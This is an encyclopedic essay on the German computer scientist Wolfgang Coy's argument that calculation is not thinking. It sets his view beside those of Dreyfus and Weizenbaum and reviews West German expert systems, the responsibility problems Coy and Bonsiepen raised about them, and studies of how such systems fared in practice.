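# Wolfgang Coy on the claims and limits of artificial intelligence

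## Wolfgang Coy and the claims he was answering

Wolfgang Coy (born 1947) is a German computer scientist who has argued since the 1980s that the larger promises of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a mistake about thinking. He describes a computer as a formal symbol machine, which changes signs according to fixed rules that refer only to the signs' shape, not their meaning. He argues that such calculation falls short of thinking because human thinking includes judgement, the trained ability to weigh a particular case and act on it, which no set of rules can replace. When people act on a computer's results, he holds, they remain responsible for what they do.

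Coy made this point most briefly in his 2009 essay *Rechnen, Denken, lebenslange Bildung* ("Calculating, thinking, lifelong education"), where he argued that even if machines had computed everything computable, the ethical questions would remain untouched. In the same essay, he says computers should help people find out what they can know, so that deciding what to do becomes easier, but he objects to people who mistake that help for thought.

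### From hardware tests to the theory of Informatik

Coy came to this view from inside the trade. He studied electrical engineering, mathematics and philosophy in Darmstadt and took a doctorate in 1975 on the complexity of hardware tests. He then worked in Dortmund, Kaiserslautern and Paris, mostly on theoretical computer science. These details come from FIfF's *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang Coy* (2018), a speech in Coy's honour by Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a friend and former colleague. (FIfF is the German forum of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility.)

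In 1979 Coy became a professor at the University of Bremen, where a handful of people were setting up a degree in Informatik, or computer science. They made project work and a subject called "Informatik and society" compulsory. Coy's own research moved towards computer architecture, software engineering, graphics and AI, partly because the degree needed someone to teach them. In 1996 he moved to a chair in "Informatik in education and society" at the Humboldt University in Berlin, which he held until he retired in 2013. There he developed his best-known phrase, the "Turing galaxy", for a culture that computers shape as thoroughly as the printing press shaped the one before it.

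His political commitments date from the Bremen years. In *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?*, his speech of thanks for the medal, Coy (2018) explained why FIfF was founded in 1984. West Germany was then arguing about the stationing of new nuclear missiles, and the board of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the country's main computing society, declared that ethical questions were not its business. FIfF's founders disagreed, but nearly all of them kept their GI membership. The GI set up a group on responsibility in 1987 and adopted ethical guidelines in 1994, which Coy helped to revise in 2018.

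### Weak AI, strong AI and the expert system

Researchers have used the name AI for two different things. Weak AI is the aim of building programs that perform single tasks for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, without claiming that the programs think. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed machine would think or be intelligent. In the German debate of the early 1990s, it was also called the "hard" AI thesis.

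In their 2021 essay *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kreowski and Krieger illustrate the difference well by comparing artificial flowers with artificial lakes. An artificial flower is not a flower, though it may look and even smell like one. An artificial lake is a lake, and differs from other lakes only in how it came about. Adherents of strong AI, by far the smaller camp according to Kreowski and Krieger, expect artificial intelligence to be real intelligence, just as an artificial lake is a real lake. Everyone else in the field can be content with systems that only resemble intelligence, as the artificial flower resembles a flower.

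A program that beats a chess champion is a clear success for weak AI. It is evidence for strong AI only if one adds a further premise, such as that nothing could play chess so well without thinking, and Coy disputes that premise.

The field's founding document falls between the two. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester applied for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Seising (2023) quotes their working assumption in *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, a history of AI in West Germany. They assumed that people could in principle describe any feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. This is as broad as strong AI, since it covers every part of intelligence. But it claims only that a machine could simulate intelligence, so one could accept it and still deny that the machine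 thinks.

Seising notes that the English word "intelligence" often refers to news or the gathering of it, whereas the German *Intelligenz* has since the Middle Ages meant the ability of living beings to reason, learn and act with a purpose. *Künstliche Intelligenz* therefore sounds more like a claim about minds than "artificial intelligence" does, which may have sharpened the dispute.

In the 2009 essay, Coy complains that the Dartmouth programme's leading example changed from decade to decade, from Turing's test (can a machine pass for a human in written conversation?) to chess, then to understanding language, robots and swarms. Coy adds that none of this brought anyone much closer to answering whether a machine can think. A defender of AI could reply that researchers dropped chess because machines had won at it. This is a fair defence of weak AI, but whether it also defends strong AI depends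 again on the missing premise.

In the 1980s the usual example of artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules and facts obtained from human specialists. To build one for repairing pumps, developers interview an experienced mechanic and write down the answers as conditional rules, such as "if the pressure drops while the motor runs at normal speed, suspect a leak." These rules form the knowledge base, and a separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies them. It takes the facts of a new case, looks for rules whose conditions fit, adds their conclusions to the facts and repeats the process until it reaches a diagnosis or no more rules apply. The program does this by comparing strings of characters and does not need to know what a leak is, which makes it a very pure example of Coy's formal symbol machine.

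Taken at face value, such a program belongs to weak AI. But its name suggests a machine with an expert's abilities, and people bought it expecting that.

### Why West Germany expected so much

Seising writes that academics at West German universities rejected AI for years. The people who did the early work mostly came from other fields and did not always think of themselves as AI researchers. Hans-Hellmut Nagel, a physicist by training, analysed sequences of images in Hamburg. In the 1960s Gerd Veenker, a mathematician, was in Tübingen writing programs that proved theorems, probably the first in Germany to do so. At the Institute for the German Language, a project called PLIDIS set out to build a problem-solving information system that people could question in German. Its staff gradually moved from linguistics towards AI and fell short of their hopes for the project.

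Then, within a few years, AI went from a neglected subject to a high technology with heavy public funding. Expert systems were a major reason. American researchers had developed them in the 1970s, and they shaped West German AI in the 1980s.

The prospect of writing down a specialist's knowledge as rules attracted industry. Such knowledge is scarce and expensive, and it leaves the firm when the specialist retires. As a set of rules, it would become a product that a company could copy, sell and run at night. Theorem provers had offered managers nothing of the kind. Governments also feared falling behind, even if they only partly believed the forecasts. Japan began its "Fifth Generation" programme in 1982, a ten-year state effort to build computers designed for logical inference, and the United States, Britain and the European Community soon had large programmes of their own.

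Public money and business interests became closely entangled, for example at the Gesellschaft für Mathematik und Datenverarbeitung, a large state-backed computing research centre. The most durable product of the period is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). DFKI (2018) looked back in its newsletter on thirty years as a public-private partnership, which puts its founding in 1988.

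Coy was answering two claims, one stronger than the other. Strong AI was a philosophical thesis with few committed adherents. The commercial promise of expert systems was a much more modest claim about minds, but it had funding, and it also depended on the assumption that what a competent person knows can be turned into rules. An argument against strong AI does not necessarily refute the commercial promise, because a program can be useful without thinking, so Coy wrote a separate argument against that promise.

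### "Industrieroboter" and the project on a theory of Informatik

Coy began with strong AI in *Industrieroboter. Zur Archäologie der Zweiten Schöpfung* ("Industrial robots: on the archaeology of the second creation"), an essay of about 160 pages published by Rotbuch in Berlin. In the medal speech published by FIfF, Kreowski says the book covers the spread of robots through industry and places it in the longer history of technical attempts since the Renaissance at a "second creation". The third part deals with strong AI and its plans for thinking machines, which Coy treats as illusions. Kreowski, a friend of Coy's, wants the book made compulsory reading, but he gives the third part's verdict without the reasoning behind it. Coy's later writings are the place to look for that reasoning.

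Sources disagree about the book's date. Kreowski and Krieger give 1988 when they list it with books by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum as early criticism of strong AI. This is almost certainly a slip. Coy gives 1985 on his Humboldt University staff page, *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Coy*, as does Kreowski in his 2018 speech. The bibliography accompanying Booss-Bavnbek's *Zeit und Verstehen* (2012), a contribution to a volume of essays for Coy, also gives 1985.

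The three-year difference is of some interest because it means Coy was not judging with hindsight. In 1985 enthusiasm for expert systems was still growing, and the German research centre for AI did not yet exist.

His next large project was about his own discipline, Informatik. In 1989 he published an article titled "Do we need a theory of Informatik?", and by 1992 he was calling for one under the title "For a theory of Informatik!". He wanted an account of what kind of discipline Informatik is and what its products do to the people who work with them. This was different from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what machines can compute and what resources they need to do it.

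According to *Theorie der Informatik zwischen den Stühlen* (Siefkes, 2007), the work began with a project that Coy led from 1988 to 1992 with money from the federal ministry of research. Dirk Siefkes, a theoretical computer scientist in Berlin who took part, defines a theory of a field as a position outside the field that people inside it support, because outsiders alone know too little about the subject and insiders alone lack distance.

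The main result was *Sichtweisen der Informatik* ("Views of Informatik", 1992), a volume edited by Coy and six others. Its sections on foundations and on culture concern Informatik as a science, while those on work and on ethics concern its applications. Siefkes, himself one of the editors, thinks that calling the two sides "views" plays down a real conflict between those who develop systems and those who have to use them, and that the volume does nothing to work through it. He and two of the other editors, Frieder Nake and Arno Rolf, returned to the subject at three conferences between 2001 and 2003. By his own account, they had not settled it by 2007.

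How Informatik defines its subject bears on the question of whether machines think. If it is only the mathematics of symbol processing, meaning and purpose lie outside its subject, and it is easy to assume that they too will turn out to be symbol processing. A discipline that also has to account for the people who supply the rules and live with the output must consider how those people differ from the machine. Coy later called Informatik a new type of technical science, growing out of a successful practice into a science that reflects on itself.

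### The texts and talks

Coy never gathered his argument about AI into one definitive book, but made it over three decades to a wide range of audiences. In November 1996 he spoke on expert systems to a congress of intensive-care doctors in the Vienna Hofburg, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Jahresbericht 1996 iBUG*. Another audience was the VDI, the association of German engineers, which took a serious interest in the dispute. Its collection *Künstliche Intelligenz*, on the guiding ideas of AI and who can take responsibility for them, opens with a section on computers and the image of the human being, including a chapter on the mind as a computer and a phenomenological critique of AI.

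The table lists the main statements of the position. dblp, an online computer science bibliography, confirms that "Defining Discipline" dates from 1997. The 1992 and 2016 talks survive as third-person summaries, so the wording is that of the summary writers.

| Year | Text or talk | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | *Industrieroboter* | Essay on robots and the "second creation"; the third part is against strong AI |
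| 1989 | *Erfahrung und Berechnung* ("Experience and calculation") | Book with Lena Bonsiepen, a critique of expert systems |
| 1992 | Talk to the VDI | Address to engineers, with forecasts about AI |
| 1993 | "Reduziertes Denken" ("Reduced thinking") | Chapter on Informatik as heir to the formalist programme in mathematics |
| 1994 | *Die maschinelle Kunst des Denkens* ("The mechanical art of thinking") | Volume on the prospects and limits of AI, edited with Günther Cyranek |
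| 1996 | Talk in Vienna | Address to intensive-care doctors on expert systems, AI and networked computers |
| 1997 | "Defining Discipline" | Chapter in an English-language volume on the foundations of computer science |
| 2009 | "Rechnen, Denken, lebenslange Bildung" | Short essay on Turing, Kant and judgement |
| 2016 | Talk at the FIfF conference | Address to fellow members of the forum |
| 2018 | "Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?" | Weizenbaum Medal speech on ethics and argument in Informatik |

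Unlike the others, the medal speech is about teaching ethics. Coy approaches the subject through the history of formal reasoning, from Euclid's axioms, through Leibniz's hope that two people in a dispute would one day calculate who was right, to Turing's model of computation. He calls this kind of reasoning a monologue, which a person can carry out alone without being disturbed by anyone else's thoughts. An ethical conflict, however, involves other people who disagree but still have to find something they can do together.

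## Why Coy holds that calculation is not thinking

Coy's case against strong AI starts from a definition of calculating. In the 2009 essay, Coy takes it from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1937 published an exact account of what it means to compute a number. While other logicians were building formal systems for this purpose, Turing described a person working with pencil, eraser and squared paper, following fixed instructions, and called this person a "paper machine". Coy pictures this person as a well-behaved schoolchild doing sums.

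### Adding one without knowing it

The child looks at a single square, which is blank or holds one sign from a small, familiar set. The child is also in one of a few "working states", which means remembering which instructions currently apply. The state and the sign together determine whether the child changes the sign, moves one square left or right, or stops. Turing argued that these operations cover everything people do when they compute a number.

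Martin Warnke's *Das Medium in Turings Maschine* (1997), a chapter in a volume he edited with Coy and Georg Christoph Tholen, gives a rule table short enough to follow by hand. The table's only sign is a stroke, and its states are q1, q2 and q3.

| State | If the square is blank | If the square holds a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | Move right, stay in q1 | Move right, change to q2 |
| q2 | Write a stroke, change to q3 | Move right, stay in q2 |
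| q3 | (no rule needed) | Stop |

Five squares in a row hold a blank, three strokes and another blank. The child starts on the left in q1, finds a blank and moves right. The next square holds a stroke, so the child moves right again and changes to q2. Two more strokes follow, and each time the child moves right. The fifth square is blank, so the child writes a stroke there and changes to q3. The square now holds a stroke, and the rule for q3 is to stop. After six steps, the row holds four strokes instead of three.

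The same table turns thirty strokes into thirty-one. It is a program for adding one, but the child need not know that, or even that the strokes stand for a number rather than, say, posts in a drawing of a fence. Warnke says more generally that someone with no intelligence at all can carry out an algorithm, and so can a machine. Whoever laid out the strokes and reads the result knows that this is addition. A formal symbol machine, in Coy's sense, is a device that does what the child does here.

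Turing also saw that nobody has to build a new machine for each task. One can write a rule table as a row of signs and give it to another machine, whose rules are to find each step in the table and carry it out. Turing called this the universal machine, and a computer running a program works on the same principle. If thinking consists in following some rule table, however long, then a computer with enough memory could think. Coy therefore has to deny that thinking consists in following a rule table.

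### The step from calculating to thinking

The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a fixed procedure. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "fixed procedure" began as an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that all the different attempts to make this idea exact have led to equivalent definitions. Coy made this point in 1994, in a passage that Grassmuck translates in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to the Turing Galaxy* (2007). Coy does not dispute the thesis.

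Coy disputes Turing's much broader thesis about thinking, which claims that the brain's activity, and therefore all thinking, can be reduced to the steps of a Turing machine. He finds two assumptions behind it. The first is that all thinking can be described formally, in symbols, as inference, so that a paper machine with the right program could do it. The second is that because a brain has a finite molecular structure, finite calculi, meaning finite stocks of signs and rules, should be enough to describe all its inferences. If both assumptions hold, every thought is a calculation, and by the Church-Turing thesis a Turing machine can carry it out.

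The Church-Turing thesis does not imply that thinking is calculation. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the belief that it does the "Church-Turing fallacy", and the blog post *The Church-Turing Fallacy* explains that the thesis leaves open which physical systems compute. Part of the confusion comes from vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), "effective" and "mechanical" are technical terms in logic for a kind of method and do not have their everyday meaning. Even specialists can make this mistake. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a post on the same blog, a philosopher who had written the entry on AI for a 2006 encyclopedia describes opening the printed book and being astonished that the entry used the thesis to conclude that computers "can reproduce mental processes".

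Coy is right to separate the two theses, which is the strongest part of his argument. His evidence that Turing held the larger thesis is weaker. He quotes Turing's remark that human memory is necessarily limited, but in the 1937 paper this remark introduces a comparison between a machine and a man computing a real number, so it concerns calculation rather than thought in general. Otherwise, Coy relies on the physicist Roger Penrose, who wrote only that it "seems likely" Turing saw all physical action, including the brain's, as reducible to that of a Turing machine. Coy concedes that Turing is rather vague on this point.

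Coy does not refute either assumption, but he sets against them a wider picture of thinking, taken from Kant, in which logic is only one part and judgement another. Someone who accepts the assumptions will answer that judgement is also inference, of a complicated kind that nobody has managed to write down. Coy can fairly say that the burden of proof lies with the person who makes this claim. His argument is strongest when it is about that burden. People can carry out calculations without understanding them, so anyone who says that calculation amounts to thought must give a further reason. Turing's 1937 paper does not give one, although the assumptions may still be true.

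### Hilbert's programme and "reduced thinking"

Coy traces Turing's assumptions to the mathematics Turing grew up with. Trogemann (2025) recounts that early in the twentieth century the mathematician David Hilbert was convinced that mathematics could be given axioms that were complete, consistent and decidable. Complete means that the rules are enough to prove every true statement, consistent that they never prove both a statement and its opposite, and decidable that a fixed procedure can determine whether any given statement follows from the axioms. To investigate such a system, mathematicians treat proofs as rows of signs and disregard what the signs mean. This is the formalist programme, and the child who adds a stroke without thinking of numbers works in a similar way.

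The programme did not reach its goal. Kurt Gödel discovered that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, as Dewdney (1995), in *Der Turing Omnibus*, explains. Turing dealt with decidability. To prove that no procedure exists for some task, one first has to define "procedure" exactly, and Turing needed the paper machine for that. With the definition in hand, he could show that some questions have no general method of solution. One is whether a given machine will ever get stuck in an endless loop or finish its work. (Not finishing need not be a fault. Trogemann points out that Turing never required a computation to end: a machine may write out the digits of pi for ever, so long as each new digit arrives after a finite time.)

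The technique of working on signs without regard to their meaning survived, and with it the computer. Coy called his 1993 chapter on this inheritance "Reduced thinking". In the 2009 essay he describes Turing's outlook as a product of the narrow formal logic of the time. He adds, citing Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, that the most important book of Turing's early childhood was *Natural Wonders Every Child Should Know*, which Coy regards as a simple popular work that reduced all the natural sciences to mechanics. Setting meaning aside was good mathematics, but Coy objects to mistaking the result for the whole of thinking. He does not object to calculation itself, and in his 2016 talk, according to the summary in FIfF-Kommunikation's *An den Enden der Informatik* (2017), he still treated it as the core of his discipline.

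This history is plausible, but it only explains how a person could come to find the assumptions natural. It doesn't show that they are false, since true beliefs have a history too. Penrose makes a more ambitious argument, using Gödel's result directly against the machines. He claims that mathematicians can see truths that no formal system can prove. Coy quotes Penrose on Turing in the 2009 essay but doesn't take up this argument, which is probably for the better. As Warnke notes, the limits of computability also apply to human calculators as long as they follow the rules. Whether human thought as a whole follows such rules is the point in dispute.

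### Turing's child machine

Coy's portrait of Turing is a little too simple. He himself quotes the end of Turing's 1950 paper, which proposes starting either with chess or by giving a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child. Coy takes this to show that Turing was unconcerned about the difficulties. Warnke takes it more seriously and collects related passages from Turing's papers and lectures.

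Turing's account of the mind in these passages has little in common with inference from axioms. He traces an adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggests writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, with a teacher who has one key for pleasure and one for displeasure. He admits that ordinary schooling would not work, since the machine has no legs and could not go out to fill the coal scuttle. He also holds that people develop no intellectual abilities in isolation and spend their first twenty years learning techniques from others. He would give the machine a tape of random digits for making choices.

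The passages also separate two ideas that Coy joins. One can deny that thinking is formal inference and still believe that everything a learning machine does comes down to Turing-machine steps. As Warnke shows, once the education ends, the machine has a finite program and its output is computable from its input. If the teacher follows fixed guidelines, one can program those too, and teacher and pupil together make one larger calculating machine. Much the same is true of neural networks, which adjust to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the VDI's conference report *Künstliche Intelligenz* (1994), the editors held that such networks differ from the older symbol processing only in method, since both approaches model the mind as an automaton. An objection to "thinking is inference" therefore does not refute Turing's thesis about thinking in its broadest form. To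 refute that, Coy needs a reason why no calculation, learned or written, could amount to thought.

Warnke argues that intelligence is not a computable function, so people must keep intervening from outside. On this argument, the teacher's reactions must be non-computable, because otherwise the machine would not need them. This does not follow, since a pupil can need a teacher's help with a sum that has a computable answer. Warnke also observes that a digital television goes beyond the computable when it transmits the lottery draw or the noise after the end of broadcasting. Nobody would call the television intelligent for that, so non-computable output is at least not a sign of a mind.

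### The thermostat and the word "I"

Coy addressed the "hard" AI thesis in September 1992, at a VDI symposium in Bonn. According to the VDI's account of the talk, which Coy approved, he thought it trivial that machines can do some intelligent things. Computers do certain calculations faster than people, and a thermostat controls the heating better than a caretaker. But he saw no sign in either case of subjectivity (being someone, with a point of view) or intentionality (having thoughts that are about something). He held that thermostats do not think, and that machines can say "I" but cannot mean it. In his view, machines do not become persons and bear no responsibility.

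The thermostat is a good example because the caretaker does use intelligence. He notices that the weather has turned and remembers that the top floor is always cold, and he adjusts the boiler. A strip of metal that bends with the temperature gets a better result without doing any of this. So doing better than a thinking person at a task is not proof of thinking. The argument about chess champions has an unstated premise, that nothing could play so well without thought. Anyone who relies on that premise must explain why chess requires thought when controlling the heating does not.

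The thermostat is a limited example, however, because it responds to one quantity with a couple of actions, whereas Turing's test allows questions on any subject. Someone could agree that excellence at a single task proves nothing and still think that competence at nearly all tasks would be evidence of a mind. The example undermines an argument for strong AI, but it does not show that strong AI is false, since a machine might have a mind even if no performance could prove it.

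Coy's remark about "I" is meant to be such an argument, or at least to state its conclusion. In the VDI's account, the impossibility holds a priori, whatever one might find out about particular machines. The account contains no derivation of this very strong claim, but the paper machine suggests a possible one. If a machine's rules refer only to the shapes of signs, the machine treats the word "I" as the child treats the stroke, as a mark to be put in the right place, and meaning would have to come from somewhere else.

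But nerve cells do not respond to meanings either, only to chemical and electrical signals, and yet people mean "I" when they say it. To reject this comparison, Coy would have to show that a brain does something no system of rule-governed steps could do, which returns the argument to Turing's thesis about thinking. His claim about "I" assumes that the thesis is false, so it cannot also prove that. The claim does make clear that Coy thinks machines lack something other than good performance, since a program that used the word "I" flawlessly would not persuade him.

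### Cursing the bucket

Coy held that machines do not think, and in his 1992 talk he explained why people keep suspecting that they do. Human beings, he said, project meaningful experience onto objects and produce more meaning than the world requires. A man who trips over a bucket curses it, and the same tendency leads him to suspect a partner or an intelligence in his PC. According to the VDI's account, Coy traced this habit from alchemy through astrology and Hegel's idea of reason at work in history to AI and neural computing. He also credited the reading of causal chains as meaning with the triumphs of science, so he did not regard the habit as merely foolish. In his view, the idea of an independent machine intelligence comes from this constant search for sense, not from any human-like mimicry by machines. He called the idea a "genetic error", apparently meaning that the mistake lies in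 how the belief arises.

If people readily sense someone behind a bucket, their feeling that there is someone behind the screen is weak evidence, and a test that depends on that feeling is much less convincing. But the diagnosis cannot settle whether the feeling is ever correct. People also attribute minds to one another without being able to inspect them, presumably using some of the same mental abilities, and in that case they are right. We know that a bucket has no mind because we know what buckets are, not because we can explain why people curse at them.

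### Electronic brain, tool, medium

Coy thought the language people used for computers had encouraged the projection. In the 1950s the leading metaphor was the "electronic brain", and he suspected that AI owed some of its subliminal appeal to the phrase. Expectations fell in the 1960s, and people spoke of machine systems or, at most, machine families. Towards the end of that decade, partly because of the political climate, the computer came to be seen as a tool, and research began on interactive programming, computer-aided design and the personal computer. The large networks of the 1980s then made it a medium of communication.

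In *Defining Discipline* (1997), Coy traces a similar history through machines rather than metaphors. Before the sixties, computers were laboratory instruments for fast calculation. The IBM /360 family brought business data processing, the microprocessor put computers in ordinary offices, and networking made them digital media. Coy lists artificial intelligence, intelligent agents and the paperless office among the projections of an Informatik that aimed at complete automation and regarded human involvement as a nuisance. He writes that people now consider most of these "dreams of the past". He concludes that viewing the computer as an automaton is too narrow for the future of the discipline, whose programs will mainly serve to acquire, store and present knowledge.

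The ranking is most explicit in the 1992 talk, where Coy called AI a second-order effect within a much larger change caused by networked media. He told the engineers that their question about AI's image of the human being was already outdated, a view of the future from 1965. He said they could discuss the technical consequences without settling the philosophy. When asked, in effect, whether one had to believe in AI to do so, he quoted the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that a horseshoe brings luck even to people who do not believe in it.

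This judgement about social importance is independent of the argument about thinking, because networks could matter more or less than AI whether or not machines think. It was also hard to test, because the same event could support either side. Coy took the Gulf War of 1991 as a macabre demonstration that computers develop their potential as the basis of new media, not of AI. At the same symposium, R. Haberbeck of Siemens Nixdorf called the war an extensive and technically successful application of AI, without which the United States could not have fought it in that way.

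The media view is more closely connected to the question of minds. According to Grassmuck, Coy wanted to replace the popular picture of the computer as an automaton, which leads to AI, with that of a medium, which organises relations between people. In a medium, the "I" on the page or screen belongs to the person who wrote it, as it does in a letter. This describes email well, but it fits less well when a program has composed the sentence, because the "I" may then belong to no one person. Coy then has to rely on the claim that the machine cannot mean what it writes.

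## Experience, judgement and responsibility: Coy beside Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

A critic of AI who says that thinking is more than following rules needs to explain what else it involves. Coy's answer is judgement. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had earlier pointed to experience. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who also wrote before Coy, was more concerned with which decisions people should keep for themselves than with what machines lack.

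### Dreyfus: the expert has no rules to hand over

Dreyfus's argument is about skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver follows rules that anyone could write down, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice the driver also begins to listen to the engine, and later to choose a plan for each situation and carry it out, which the brothers call competence. Expert drivers see what to do because the traffic resembles thousands of situations they have been in, and they act without applying rules or choosing a plan.

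Builders of expert systems assumed that experts still use rules they have forgotten, and that a patient interviewer can recover them. The Dreyfus brothers thought there were no such rules to recover. They argued that experts pressed for a rule fall back on what beginners learn, so a program built from their answers will perform like a competent beginner. They proposed calling such programs "competent systems". Frederichs and Rader (1993) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis*, a study from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, that this view gained ground. Writing with Douglas Lenat in 1990, even Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, conceded that existing programs reached only the level of a "competent practitioner", though the two did not cite the brothers.

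Dreyfus thought that adding more rules could not, in principle, solve this problem, as Riegler explains in *Konstruierte Illusionen*. A program has to pick out the few facts that matter now from everything it represents. Rules for doing so have exceptions that depend on the circumstances, and those exceptions need rules too. People rarely have this trouble, because they come to a situation with a background of habits and expectations that they could never list in full. Dreyfus had also argued in 1965 that the body plays a crucial part in intelligent behaviour.

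Dreyfus won over Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU had answered questions and obeyed commands in English about a simulated world of toy blocks. Researchers hoped to enlarge such small worlds until they covered everyday life. Winograd's attempt to build meaning out of grammatical elements failed, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book attacking the approach.

Other researchers were less impressed. Seymour Papert of MIT complained that Dreyfus declared programs impossible that a beginner could write. Chess provides a better objection. According to Riegler, Dreyfus counted chess and medical diagnosis among the fields where people are intuitive experts, and held that machines could never match them there. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does. Dreyfus may well be right about how grandmasters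 play, but a machine does not have to play that way to win. His argument is very good against programs that store an expert's rules, but much weaker against programs that get results by other means, including those that learn from examples.

### Weizenbaum: the wrong kind of judge

Weizenbaum is best known for ELIZA, a 1966 program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and turned them into a reply. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist. Riegler remarks that ELIZA mainly showed how simple and keyword-driven human conversation can be. Weizenbaum was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment.

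Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are things computers ought not to do, even if they can. John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. A computer might reach the correct decision in some cases, but on a basis that no human being should accept. He held that human understanding comes from having a body, growing up among other people and knowing that one will die. He believed that however intelligent a machine becomes, its intelligence will be alien to human concerns, and that it should not sentence anyone.

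His second argument was about large programs that teams write and patch over many years until nobody understands them. The people who rely on such a program can no longer state or change the criteria it uses to make decisions, and when something goes wrong, each of them can blame the machine.

Better computers would not refute the first argument, since Weizenbaum has already granted that they may decide correctly. But the argument requires the premise that a just sentence must come from someone who understands what prison is like. Many people would reject that premise, and a defendant might prefer a consistent machine to a tired or prejudiced judge. The premise is also a claim about justice, on which computer scientists have no special authority. The second argument depends on facts about particular programs, and writing programs that people can follow could at least partly answer it.

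### "Experience and calculation"

Coy and Lena Bonsiepen, who wrote several texts on expert systems together, examined them in *Erfahrung und Berechnung* (1989), when people still hoped they would succeed commercially. The book is a technology assessment, in which they test whether a technology is feasible, whether it can establish itself, whether society can live with it, and whether people want it. Dreyfus's argument is about the first test and Weizenbaum's is about the last. Coy and Bonsiepen also cover much that lies between them, including market surveys, software engineering, skilled work, liability and research funding.

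One of their objections is to the term "knowledge-based". As Frederichs and Rader report it, such a system only manipulates strings of characters, which become knowledge when people use them. A repair manual also consists of strings, and nobody minds saying it contains knowledge, because nobody expects it to examine the machine. But when a program returns a diagnosis, the word "knowledge" encourages the user to think that something has considered the case.

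The book has separate case studies of the two most celebrated systems, R1 and Prospector. Digital Equipment used R1, later called XCON, to work out complete configurations of its VAX computers from customers' orders. Coy and Bonsiepen tell its story as a "rise and fall". Prospector estimated from geological observations whether a site was likely to contain ore, and became famous for its part in the search for a molybdenum deposit in Washington State. They titled that study "El Dorado and the way there".

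XCON became hard to maintain, and Frederichs and Rader quote a 1990 verdict that it was an "unmaintainable dinosaur". In theory, one extends an expert system by adding a rule for each new case, but the inference engine may combine the new rule with any of the old ones in cases that the rule's author never considered. As the number of rules grows, it becomes harder to predict what the program will do.

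Still, XCON did useful work in a real company for years, which is more than its critics would lead one to expect. Stuart Dreyfus's explanation was that such systems could succeed where the task is one of calculation, where people diagnosing faults also spend much of their time in manuals, or where less than human performance is enough. Configuring a computer from a catalogue is close to calculation. Searching for ore is a different kind of task, and a good result in one place is poor evidence about the next.

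Coy and Bonsiepen also devote a section to the "shifting and loss of responsibility". Suppose a mechanic follows the advice of the pump-repair program described earlier, and the pump bursts. The mechanic trusted the program, and the programmers wrote down what the specialist told them. The specialist was describing typical pumps and never saw this one. They all did their jobs, but nobody judged whether the advice suited this pump. This is close to Weizenbaum's second argument, but the problem can arise even with a program small enough to understand, if the mechanic has stopped looking at the pump.

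Their remedy is to design programs that have the character of tools and serve a social purpose. A carpenter can see what a chisel is doing and put it down. By analogy, a repair program might look up pressures and check the mechanic's conclusion for contradictions, but leave the diagnosis to the mechanic. Winograd and Flores also wanted computers to be tools. As Riegler reports their reasoning, people use language to make promises and commitments, but a computer cannot commit itself to anything, so it can help people talk to each other but cannot take part in the conversation.

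Coy did not remain committed to the word "tool", and according to the VDI's account of his 1992 talk, he found neither it nor "medium" much help as a guiding idea for the discipline. The principle also has a practical weakness, because it works only if the user can tell why the program gives the advice it does. Expert systems were supposed to have an explanation component for this purpose. According to Frederichs and Rader, few of these components explained anything to users, and at best they listed which rules the program had used and when.

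### What the developers found

Frederichs and Rader wanted to know how the criticism had fared in practice. They had planned to study expert systems in use but found few, and many of those users still regarded their systems as provisional experiments. So in 1989 and 1990 they instead interviewed 16 developers at 12 sites. Nine of the sites were commercial software houses or consultancies, two were university projects and one was a small group inside a company.

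The interviews lasted about two hours and followed a guide that the firms had received a week before. Frederichs and Rader did not record them, so that people would speak more freely, and wrote the minutes together straight afterwards. They chose the firms from a trade directory, partly by how many they could visit on one trip. They did not ask for demonstrations, and they warn that developers have reason to be optimistic about their own products. Only three of the firms had completed or begun ten or more projects. The others had between one and four, and few of those were ready for use.

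Even so, the trends they describe are informative, because some of them go against what the developers had originally been selling:

- Developers were giving up stand-alone expert systems and building knowledge-based parts into ordinary software.
- They were moving away from systems made purely of rules.
- They cared less about human intelligence as a standard of comparison.
- More and more of them did without ready-made "shells" (expert systems with an empty knowledge base) and without the explanation component.

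The developers sounded confident while their customers were reticent. Frederichs and Rader think this is because customers benefited from the software house's advice during development as well as from the finished program. The advice was hard to defend to a board that had paid for an artificial expert.

BASF, the chemicals company, had a similar experience. G. Klett of its central computing department told the 1992 VDI symposium that the company had started about 20 projects after 1985, from catalyst design to advice for control-room operators, but the great breakthrough never came. BASF now delivered such systems with a leaflet like those in medicine boxes, listing side effects and reasons not to use them. Still, many specialists had revised their knowledge when they had to state it explicitly. One man who used to run a distillation column by hand ran it quite differently after helping to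 test an automatic controller.

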